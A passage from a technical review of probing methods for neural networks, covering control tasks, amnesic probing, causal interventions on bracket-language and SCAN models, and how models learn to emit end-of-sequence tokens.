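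They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a real part of knowing a language. Instead, they keep the real labels and replace the representation with something simpler, such as the identity of the word. They define the gain as the additional information in the full representation. For parts of speech, multilingual BERT improved on simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages.

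On brackets, their method measures the effect of surface cues in bits. At m = 4, position and the latest token reduce the uncertainty about whether a sequence may end from 0.54 bits to 0.25. A perfect probe can therefore gain at most 0.25 bits over these cues, less than half of the original uncertainty.

The two positions may differ less than they appear to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) defends the distinction between a representation encoding the task and a probe learning it. It also shows that selectivity and information gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe, up to terms that don't affect the choice, and that the two largely agree in experiments.

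Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from hidden states. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats. The description length is the total number of bits sent, which is smaller when the probe needs fewer examples to become accurate.

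On ELMo's word vectors, a nonlinear probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity was negative. Description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, correctly indicating that the real tags were easier to learn. Description length also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while description length was 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones.

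Measuring how many labelled strings the probe needs would help with the 2020 bracket models, whose in-domain probe scores were all 1.0, because two models with perfect final scores could still differ greatly in that number. The method requires only an ordinary probe, refitted on larger and larger sets of whole strings.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a more basic problem with control tasks. They compared three ways of extracting parts of speech from GPT-2: logistic regression, a probe with hidden layers, and a learned prompt that makes the model itself produce the tag. They also tried all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

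| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 points | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 points | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 points | 38.8% | 35.8% |

By selectivity, the prompt was the worst method, because it learned random tags most easily. On the random network, it barely beat the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. By that test it was the best method, since its success depended almost entirely on what GPT-2 had learned. The two rankings conflict because control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe's capacity. As the last column shows, it fell sharply for all three methods when the weights were random, which means that trained representations make even arbitrary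 labels easier to learn.

Easy separability can distort comparisons of +EOS and -EOS models. A model that tracks its stack well should have tight, distinct clusters of hidden states, which would make it easier for the probe to learn random labels on stack states. Its selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, could then be lower than that of a model with disordered hidden states. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies for each model, because the difference alone could rank the models in the wrong order.

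## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A may-end probe can pass every control described so far and still read information that the model doesn't use. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden state, and used if changing it changes what the model does. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to alter the hidden state partway through a run and measure the effect on the output.

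### Information a model keeps without needing it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training sets in which a chosen property could not help. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so a network trained on them gains nothing by representing tense. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to tell past from present.

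With one LSTM design, the probe scored 82.9% after training on mixed tenses and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would score 50%. Most of the accuracy above chance came from the pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors started out random, the scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%. These scores are still above chance, and about the same whether or not tense was useful.

In their second experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but retained less of the irrelevant information.

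A may-end probe on a -EOS model of the even-count language could likewise be reading a count that the model doesn't need.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse. They used BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. Their removal method trains a linear classifier for the property and deletes the direction it relies on. For a single weight vector w, this step is

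h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

They then train a new classifier on the altered vectors, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer.

Deleting directions can hurt a model whatever they encode, so the researchers also deleted an equal number of random directions. As another control, they gave the model the correct value of the property after the deletion and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

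| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common answer | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase ends, in the last row, are the closest property to a may-end label. A probe could read them from BERT's final vectors, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal.

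The phrase-end result depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in these runs. When the researchers masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-end information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small but larger than the control's. The researchers also suggested that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case removing the information at the last layer would be too late to affect its predictions.

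### Depth and attention in bracket transformers

Sharma and colleagues ran similar tests on brackets, using two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The base models learned Dyck-(20,10) from 10,000 strings, and four harder versions used 20 to 40 bracket types, depth limits of 10 to 18, and 200,000 strings. Every model scored at least 98% on long-distance accuracy, which is how often a model picks the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket is at least ten positions back.

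A linear probe could read depth from these models, but removing the probe's directions caused no drop in long-distance accuracy on the harder versions. The team also removed directions that encode how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. Removing two of these directions did not lower accuracy and removing eight lowered it by 0.015, while removing two random directions lowered it by 0.197 and removing eight lowered it by 0.485. Removing random directions probably lowered accuracy more because it also removed some of the information about bracket type, which the prediction needs. With 16 distance directions removed, the drop in accuracy grew to 0.316 and varied widely.

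Interfering with attention had a much larger effect. An attention head lets each position collect information from earlier positions, giving each a weight. At the relevant positions, about 98% of the second layer's attention weight goes to the opening bracket that needs closing. Blocking that connection lowered long-distance accuracy on the harder versions by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

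They located the step more precisely by changing the type of one opening bracket, so that the model chose the wrong closing bracket, and then copying in hidden states from the correct run. Copying states from before the second layer's attention repaired none of the predictions, while copying them from after it repaired all of them. They note that the later copies were guaranteed to work, because nothing after that point depends on the altered bracket. The failure of the earlier copies is more informative, because it shows that the model had not yet retrieved the bracket type.

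*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* concludes from another test that the attention mechanism probably uses depth and distance information, although the paper's title suggests that the model doesn't. To assign attention, the model computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each earlier one, and gives more weight where the two align. The researchers removed the components of both vectors along the probes' directions. With 8, 16 and 32 dimensions removed, the weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890, respectively. However, they report no random control for this test, and removing eight random directions from the hidden state had already been very damaging.

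Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, give another reason to think depth matters. They also trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(20,10), and in their plots the first layer appears to compute depth. The second appears to use depth to find the latest unmatched bracket, the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Their evidence comes mostly from low-dimensional projections, which they show can misrepresent how a model behaves on unfamiliar bracket structures.

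The results could be consistent if Sharma and colleagues removed depth after the model had already used it. Their probes read the output of the final block. If they also removed depth there, the removal couldn't affect the second layer's attention, and it would show only that the output layer doesn't need depth to choose between types of closing bracket.

Their test of the top bracket's type shows why null results need caution. A linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy, yet removing the direction it found did far less damage than blocking attention. The researchers took this to mean that the model uses the type in its attention pattern and not in the hidden state. But the output layer reads only the final hidden state, so that state must carry the type for the model to choose the right bracket. More likely, the removal left enough information about the type for the model to use.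 Fitting a new probe after the removal would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Different solutions to the same language

The result for the blocked connection may also be specific to these models. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* examined two-layer transformers trained on Dyck-(2,4), all at least 97% accurate at predicting closing brackets. Most did not concentrate their attention on the latest unmatched bracket. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was about 2.2 on a test prefix, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns.

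The paper proves that even uniform attention, which weights every earlier token equally, can solve the language. The proof relies on a balance condition. Inserting a matched pair such as `()` into a prefix doesn't change the legal continuations, so the two brackets' contributions must cancel in an ideal model. When uniform attention adds up all the contributions, only those from the brackets still open and a special start token remain.

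When the stack is empty, the brackets' contributions cancel and only the start token's is left, so no single connection carries the information that the string may end. Blocking the connection to one half of a matched pair would leave the other half uncancelled, so blocking a random connection could do much more harm in such a model than it did in Sharma's.

Another theorem shows that, for almost any weight matrix in a large enough random transformer, there are two ways to prune the network that leave this matrix the same but produce networks that compute quite different functions. Inspecting the matrix alone therefore cannot reveal which function a network computes. This limit does not apply to interventions, which measure the behaviour of the whole network. But an intervention on one trained network shows only how that network works, and another with equal accuracy may work differently,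 so may-end interventions need to be repeated on networks from several training runs.

### What the bracket score leaves out

Sharma's null result leaves open whether models use the may-end label, even though a bracket string may end only at depth zero. Long-distance accuracy covers only positions where the next token closes a bracket, and the stack is never empty there. A removal could therefore destroy the model's ability to recognise an empty stack without changing this score.

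The models could have provided the missing evidence because they are +EOS models, trained on strings that ended with an END token, which the sampler could produce whenever the stack was empty. Neither the paper nor its appendices report the probability of END before or after an intervention. The closest figure is next-token accuracy by position, which rises from 25% to 77% near the end of a string, but it averages over all tokens and involves no intervention.

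A model could also use depth to decide when to stop but not to choose between `)` and `]`, since only the second decision requires knowing the open bracket's type. The output layer might read depth directly when deciding whether to stop. Alternatively, the second layer's attention might find no open bracket to retrieve, and the model could use that to detect an empty stack.

### An intervention for endings

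Testing the may-end label requires measuring the choice between stopping, closing and opening. The 2020 sampling rule, with no minimum length, gives the correct probabilities for two types of bracket:

| Stack | EOS | `(` | `[` | `)` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` on top, not full | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The opening brackets have the same probabilities in both rows. An intervention that affects only the may-end information should change the probabilities of EOS and the closing brackets relative to those of the opening brackets, and should leave the two opening brackets equally likely.

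A researcher first needs a direction, written here as a unit vector u. This could be the probe's weight vector, or the difference between the average hidden states at empty and non-empty stacks, scaled to length 1. Both averages should come from even positions just after a closing bracket, so that the direction doesn't also encode surface cues.

The intervention itself can take two forms:

- Removal sets u·h to its overall average ā at every position: h′ = h + (ā − u·h)u.
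- A shift sets u·h to its average a in the opposite class, so a non-empty stack looks empty along this direction, or the reverse: h′ = h + (a − u·h)u.

Removing the difference between the averages makes the average hidden state the same for both labels, so no linear probe can achieve a lower average logistic loss than the best constant guess. This is because the logistic loss is convex, which means a linear probe's average loss is never lower than it would be if every state were replaced by the average for its label. Removing the probe's own w does not guarantee this, which is why amnesic probing has to repeat the step.

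Shifts are often more effective than removals. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) altered BERT's information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and checked the result with separately trained probes. On a scale where 1 means complete success, a method that shifted this information scored 1.00, and a removal method based on the same classifiers scored 0.33. The shift also changed BERT's choice of verb far more consistently. One explanation they offer is that every subject in a real sentence is either singular or plural, so it's unclear what the hidden state should look like after a removal. Bracket strings have the same problem, because the stack is always either empty or not.

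Next, as a control, the researcher applies changes of the same length in many random directions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used this control when they shifted the representation of a place or person so that the model would assign it to a different category. In Llama 3.1 8B, their directions succeeded 56% of the time, while random directions of equal length succeeded 0.14% of the time.

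Random directions are a weak control if most of the variation in the hidden states lies in a few dimensions, as in the 2020 models. A better comparison also includes directions that separate other stack states, such as `(` from `[`. Intervening on these should change which bracket the model closes without making it stop.

The final step is to measure next-token probabilities at empty and non-empty stacks. Raw probabilities can mislead because they must add up to 1. Suppose that `(` is on top, and a shift raises the score for EOS until EOS is twice as likely as an opening bracket, as at a real empty stack. The probability of `)` then falls from 0.50 to 0.33 even though its own score hasn't changed. The log-odds of `)` against `(` stay at log 2, so log-odds against an opening bracket show which scores moved.

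| Effect of shifting a non-empty stack towards "empty" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| EOS rises and the legal closing bracket falls | the same information affects stopping and closing |
| only EOS rises | the direction affects stopping, and closing relies on something else |
| only the closing bracket falls | the model uses the information for brackets but not for stopping |
| neither changes, though the probe now answers "may end" | the model doesn't use this direction at this point, or has another copy of the information |
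| random directions have similar effects | the intervention has caused general damage |

At an empty stack, the reverse shift should lower the score for EOS and raise the scores for the closing brackets. The closing-bracket scores have to be considered together, because there is no open bracket to determine which type should come next.

A -EOS model has no EOS probability to measure, so a successful shift can show only that the model uses the information to predict brackets. The even-count language gives a cleaner test. In a +EOS model, shifting the may-end information should change the probability of EOS and leave a and b equally likely. In a -EOS model, the count doesn't help predict the next symbol, so the shift should not change the predictions. If a probe can read the label from that model but the shift has no effect, the model probably doesn't use the label.

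The test should also use positions where training strings could end, or a model trained on strings of all lengths. The 2020 +EOS models never saw a short string end, so making a non-empty stack look empty at position 30 shouldn't make them stop, even if they rely on the stack at later positions.

### Where to intervene

Changing the last hidden state is the least informative option. The output layer is linear, so comparing its weights with u already shows how the change would affect each next-token score.

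Replacing the whole state just before a token is even less selective. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test on written reasoning from Qwen3.5-4B. Swapping in the state from another point in the same text made the model mention the corresponding answer option next in 70% of cases. The paper notes that this is nearly what one should expect, because the state just before a token must contain what the model needs to produce it. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases with a swap, compared with 0.3% without one.

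In a transformer, the researcher can intervene at each earlier layer and let the later ones run normally. The equivalent in an LSTM is to change both the cell c and the output h, then let the network read several more tokens. If a shift from `(` to an empty stack changed the network's record of the stack, the network should still treat the stack as empty after reading `[]`. If the effect lasts for only one token, the shift changed the readout but not the record.

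Dräger obtained such a lasting effect in a simple state space model trained to copy a sequence and then stop. Adding multiples of one fixed direction to the state at the start of the output set the number of copies. Dräger fitted this direction to the desired outputs rather than to a probe's labels. The model produced the full correct output in 91 to 97% of runs, compared with at most 0.1% for random directions of equal length. Using the average difference between states with different instructions worked in only 55 to 72% of runs, so a direction that separates two conditions may not be the best one for controlling the model.

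### When nothing changes

A null result is evidence that the model doesn't use the information only if the intervention changed that information. To check this, the researcher should fit a new probe to the altered states at the same layer and at every later one. If the new probe still works after an intervention meant to remove the information, the intervention left some of it behind or the model restored it.

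BERT's later layers can recover a property that has been removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Later layers can recover the property from correlated information or from a nonlinear form that the removal missed. An LSTM can do the same when only h has been altered, because the cell may still hold the stack.

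Other parts of a network can also compensate for a disabled component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when language models recalled facts, disabling one attention layer caused another to contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of compensation after disabling single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. A component can therefore matter in normal operation even if disabling it barely changes the output.

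To test for backup copies, the researcher can intervene at several layers at once, or on c and h together. If only the joint intervention changes EOS, the model had a second copy. Sharma and colleagues found a case of this in a small model of subject-verb agreement. Blocking the second layer's connection from verb to subject did not disrupt the model from one training run, but blocking it in both layers was catastrophic.

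### When the output changes

A large effect can be misleading if the altered state is unlike any the model produces on real strings. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a direction or unit a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural states but affects behaviour after an intervention. A shift could make EOS more likely through such a pathway even though the model never uses it to stop. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that some departures from natural states are harmless, and that in real networks, there is no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

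A partial check is to compare each altered state with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3 and found that the altered states stayed within the normal range of lengths and angles. The same interventions one token later moved the states about as far from normal but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption couldn't explain the result.

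Bracket models allow a more specific check, because their hidden states form clusters by stack state. A non-empty state shifted towards "empty" should land near the empty-stack cluster. If it lands between clusters, where no real prefix leads, the model's response is hard to interpret. Removing the probe direction is especially likely to cause this, since it gives every state the same intermediate value along it. The test should start with in-domain lengths, where the states of +EOS models stay in their usual clusters.

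Even a genuine effect doesn't mean that the model uses everything the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a probe's direction into smaller parts. The probe distinguished true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

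h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, so w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength in the current state. The team ranked the 16,384 features by how closely dᵢ aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

Removing 16 features from the overlap flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's output. The gap in flipped answers was narrower when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, where removing the overlap features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

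Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model used some of what the probe read. Most of these answers changed from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve. The study covers mainly one model, one layer and one task.

Alignment with the probe was a poor guide partly because it ignores how strongly a feature activates. When the team also accounted for this strength, 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as the whole direction. The same problem can arise with a may-end probe on an LSTM, where a unit may have a large weight but barely vary between prefixes. Ranking units by probe weight would therefore be a bad way to choose which ones to alter.

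## Comparing the probe with the model's own stopping

A +EOS model computes a probability of stopping at every position, and a researcher can compare this probability with the probe's prediction. The two can disagree at most of the positions where the sequence may legally end, even if the model has learned its training data perfectly.

The 2020 +EOS model with m = 4 was trained on strings that never ended before token 88. If the sampler forbids early endings, a training string has about 11 legal endings before that point and about two after it, where EOS follows half the time. A model that fits this data perfectly gives EOS a probability near zero at the first 11 and about 1/2 at the other two. The probe scored 1.0 at these lengths, so it identifies essentially all 13. Using the EOS probability to classify where a string may end would find only about 15% of the legal endings, and its accuracy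 of roughly 0.89 would be barely better than always predicting "cannot end".

### Four combinations

| Probe's answer | EOS probability | Example | What it implies about learned termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| may end | high | empty stack after token 88 | the model stops at a legal ending, though its reason may be something else, such as position |
| may end | low | empty stack before token 88 | the hidden state reveals that the string is complete, but the model has not learned to stop there |
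| may not end | high | a model that stops after a fixed number of tokens | if the prefix is incomplete, the model has learned a wrong stopping rule; if it is complete, the probe has missed an ending |
| may not end | low | a bracket is still open | if the prefix is incomplete, both are right; if it is complete, both have missed an ending |

A probe can be wrong in any row, so a study should fill in the table separately for complete and incomplete prefixes. It should also separate early positions from late ones, because the model above appears almost unable to detect endings before token 88 and almost perfect at detecting them after it. The table doesn't apply to a -EOS model, which has no EOS probability.

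What counts as a high EOS probability depends on the purpose. Hewitt and colleagues use a threshold ε, which suits deciding which endings a model allows. Dräger defines the EOS margin, the score for EOS minus the highest score for any other token, to predict behaviour under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The model then stops when the margin is positive. Suppose EOS has probability 0.30 at an empty stack and the two opening brackets have 0.35 each. With ε at 1/6, the model allows an ending there, but greedy decoding continues the sequence.

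Some models also have several EOS tokens, whose probabilities a researcher has to add up. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen3 base model put most of its stopping probability on an end-of-text token, while the post-trained version favoured an end-of-turn token. The base model gave the end-of-turn token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. When they trained the base model to imitate the post-trained one, the training signal penalised the end-of-text token, whose probability fell from about 0.8 to near zero. Many responses then reached the correct answer early but continued to the length limit. Treating all the EOS tokens as a single stopping action largely fixed the problem.

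A model may assign EOS a low probability at one position and still use information about stopping later. In Dräger's linear state space models, the instruction about how many copies to make affects 64 pairs of hidden units. Their contributions to the EOS scores cancel out during copying and line up near the correct stopping point. When Dräger disrupted this timing by rotating each pair's contribution by a random angle, the models still copied at least 99.9% of the content correctly but stopped at the intended step in only 1.5 to 4.7% of runs. A probe might recover the remaining count throughout, even while the EOS margin was negative.

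### Stopping in SCAN

In the bracket tests, the models read ready-made strings, so their stopping decisions couldn't affect what came next. In SCAN, the command-following task introduced earlier, the model writes the output itself.

The dataset in Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) has 20,910 commands, with outputs of 1 to 48 actions. In their length test, networks were trained on commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network on this test got 20.8% right. When Lake and Baroni ignored every attempt to stop before the correct length, its score rose to 60.2%. The network that did best across all their experiments rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%, so early stopping was not its main problem.

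Newman and colleagues call this a length-oracle evaluation. The model generates past the end of the correct output, with the probability of EOS set to zero if it has an EOS token, and the evaluator then cuts the output at the correct length. The score therefore shows whether the model can produce the right content when someone else decides where to stop. They compared three conditions on the same 22-action split, and these are the median shares of outputs that were entirely correct over five runs:

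| Model | +EOS, stops by itself | +EOS, EOS blocked | -EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The last two columns use the length oracle. Blocking EOS greatly improved the transformer's score, because the model had mostly been stopping in the wrong place. Leaving EOS out of training added only 0.05. For the LSTM, blocking EOS added only 0.02 and training without it added 0.43, so the +EOS LSTM was producing the wrong actions even when it couldn't stop.

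That 0.43 gap is the largest in the experiment and isn't typical. The split also removes a type of command from training. "Walk around left" takes eight actions, so "walk around left thrice" takes 24 and never appears in training, yet about 80% of the test commands contain an instruction of this kind. Newman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ten higher limits on training length, from 24 to 40 actions. The -EOS LSTM beat the +EOS LSTM with EOS blocked at every limit, but by a smaller margin of 0.05 to 0.25. For transformers, the difference ranged from −0.02 to 0.28.

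### Length attractors

Newman and colleagues plotted the LSTMs' hidden states to see why blocking EOS helped so little. Once EOS became the most likely token, the +EOS model's hidden state moved into a cluster, which they call a length attractor, and stayed there. In the bracket models' length manifolds, the hidden states instead kept moving and drifted with position. Blocking EOS forces the +EOS model to produce another token, but its hidden state is still one it normally reaches at the end of an output. From there, it often repeated its last action or produced irrelevant ones. The -EOS model had no such cluster, and its states kept moving between the groups associated with different actions.

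The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody moved a state out of the attractor to see whether the correct actions would resume. The plots also capture less than 30% of the variance.

One of their examples also suggests that the attractor doesn't always depend on absolute position. For "look around left thrice", the +EOS model produced 16 correct actions and then went wrong, although it had been trained on outputs of up to 22 actions. Those 16 actions are the full correct output for "look around left twice", which was short enough to be in the training range. The model may have treated the shorter task as finished. A probe trained to detect finished tasks could make the same mistake, so the probe and EOS could agree and both be wrong.

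Training with EOS doesn't always do this much damage. Lake and Baroni's best network, a small GRU (a type of recurrent network), was trained with EOS and still reached 60.2% with the length oracle, about the same as the -EOS LSTM. Newman and colleagues suggest that GRUs are worse at counting than LSTMs and so may not form length attractors.

Their third experiment, on German-English translation, was inconclusive. They trained on English sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and scored longer translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Blocking EOS raised scores considerably, in one case from 1.27 to 4.87 for a transformer at the 10-token limit. Removing EOS from training changed the length-oracle scores by −0.22 to +1.32 points, with no consistent pattern. The researchers had already removed final punctuation, but they suspected that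 ordinary sentences contain subtler clues to length, which a -EOS model can also learn.

### Absolute and relative positions

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, argue that the main cause in transformers is how the model represents position. The SCAN transformers used absolute position embeddings, which add a vector for, say, position 17 to whichever token is there. A model can then learn that outputs end at certain positions, and it never trains the vectors for later positions. With relative embeddings, attention depends on how far apart two tokens are, so no vector identifies position 17.

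They kept EOS in training, let the models stop by themselves and changed the embeddings. These are median scores for their ordinary transformer and for a Universal Transformer, which reuses the same weights in every layer:

| Longest training output | Ordinary, absolute | Ordinary, relative | Universal, absolute | Universal, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
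| 26 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 27 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

This result changes the interpretation of the 2020 experiment because it shows that a transformer trained with EOS can stop correctly on outputs well beyond its training lengths and also get the content right. EOS training is most harmful when the model can easily use absolute position as a cue. The random-cutoff result on brackets supports this, since removing a clue to position fixed the remaining errors on that task without any change to the network.

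Relative position embeddings are only a partial fix. Csordás and colleagues attribute the low scores at limits of 22 to 25 to command types missing from training. That is probably only part of the explanation at 22, because Newman and colleagues' transformers lacked the same commands and still scored 0.53 when an oracle set the output length. A length-oracle score for the relative models would show how many of their errors came from stopping. The fix also doesn't carry over to the bracket models, because LSTMs learn their own counters and have no position embeddings to replace.

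SCAN is no longer a hard test. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) solved it with a large language model and a few worked examples, by having the model break each command into shorter ones and write the repeated actions in compact Python notation. This avoids most of the difficulty of long outputs, so the result gives little evidence of whether the model can stop a long output at the right point.

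### Other causes of failure at long lengths

Research since 2025 suggests that EOS doesn't explain every failure on long strings. *On the Generalizability of Transformer Models to Code Completions of Different Lengths* (Cooper, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested four position schemes, including relative ones, and none handled unseen lengths well. The best scheme produced exact completions for 17.0% of long Java functions after training on long functions, and 3.6% after training on short ones. Stopping can't explain this drop, because the missing code was always 11 tokens long and only the input length varied. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) reports better results for SCAN, with near-perfect accuracy on extended versions of the task using learned relative positions.

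The amount of training also matters. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that a Mamba-2 model failed at long lengths only after training on at least 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found the same problem in transformers. With the usual training settings, performance on long inputs peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, substantially reduced the decline. A comparison of +EOS and -EOS models should therefore use equal amounts of training and test several checkpoints. Newman and colleagues instead trained each bracket model until it closed brackets perfectly in-domain, so one kind may have trained longer than the other.

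Image captioning models can have a different problem, stopping somewhere legal but too soon. A caption can end after any complete description, so a may-end probe would classify the end of a complete ten-word caption as legal. *The Devil is in the EOS* attributes early stopping to training on short captions. Further training to lower the EOS probability raised the PaliGemma model's average caption length from 10 words to 21. The longer captions covered more of the image but also contained more invented details. Blocking EOS instead produced captions averaging 33 words, but their coherence, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.59 to 1.89, compared with 3.25 after the further training.

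### Using the probe to stop a -EOS model

A may-end probe could give a -EOS model a way to stop, but it identifies only where a string may end, not how often it should.

Let d be 1 when the probe answers "may end" and 0 otherwise, and let r be a stopping rate that the researcher chooses. The combined system then has these next-token probabilities, where x is any bracket:

p′(EOS | prefix) = r × d

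p′(x | prefix) = (1 − r × d) × p(x | prefix)

They add up to 1 because the original bracket probabilities do. Under the 2020 sampling rule, an empty stack occurs once every 2m tokens on average, so with a perfect probe the average length is 2m/r. For m = 4:

- With r = 1, the system stops at the first empty stack, after 8 tokens on average. Every string is legal, but the system can never produce `()[]`, because it would have stopped after `()`.
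- With r = 1/2, it reproduces the original sampling rule (apart from the empty string), with an average of 16 tokens.
- With r = 1/13, the rate at which legal endings in the training strings were actual endings, it averages about 100 tokens. More than half of the strings would still be shorter than 88 tokens, the minimum in training.

The program also has to count tokens and keep r at zero until the 88th to match the training lengths. The counter is outside the network, so it can't distort the hidden states.

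*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) handles the same two questions with separate network outputs, one for how likely each symbol is to come next and one for whether it is allowed. But training these outputs can change the hidden states. A probe avoids this, which is the main reason to use one as a stopping rule.

A single false alarm can still end a string too early. Lowering r makes strings longer but doesn't make them more likely to end legally, because it reduces legal and illegal stops in the same proportion. If r is small, the share of strings that end illegally is roughly the share of the probe's "may end" answers that are wrong. At m = 4, a probe that finds every legal ending can raise a false alarm at no more than about one in 700 of the other positions if illegal endings are to stay below 1%.

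A stricter threshold does little harm in a bracket language, because the stack empties again about eight tokens later. In aⁿbⁿ, each string has only one legal ending, and missing it makes the output invalid.

Similar rules now decide when a language model should stop reasoning and give its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tests a linear probe that stops the reasoning at the first step where the probe's score reaches a threshold, so one early false alarm ends the run. *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes another method, which averages the probe's score over several consecutive steps before comparing it with the threshold. Averaging can work for reasoning because a model that has found the answer usually still has it a step later. It would fail on brackets because the stack is never empty at two consecutive positions.

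A stopping rule should also be compared with a simple baseline. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a linear probe on one layer saved 9.5% of tokens on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 7.1% for a fixed length limit. On a second set of questions, the probe did worse than the fixed limit. For brackets at m = 4, stopping at random positions would give a legal ending 12.5% of the time.

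The final test has to use strings the model generates. One wrong closing bracket makes every later ending illegal, and a probe fitted on valid strings was not trained on the hidden states that follow such an error. The ordinary -EOS models at m = 4 scored 0.86 on bracket closing at long lengths, so even a perfect may-end probe would often have stopped them after the string was already invalid. The random-cutoff models, which scored 1.0, would be a better choice.

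## Probes for the end of a response in large language models

Ordinary text seldom follows rules that determine where it may end. A chatbot asked for the capital of France could stop after "Paris", after a full sentence or after a paragraph on the city's history. Researchers therefore cannot compute may-end labels, but they can observe where a model stopped. For this reason, most probes for endings in large language models predict where the response will end, the last of the three targets introduced earlier.

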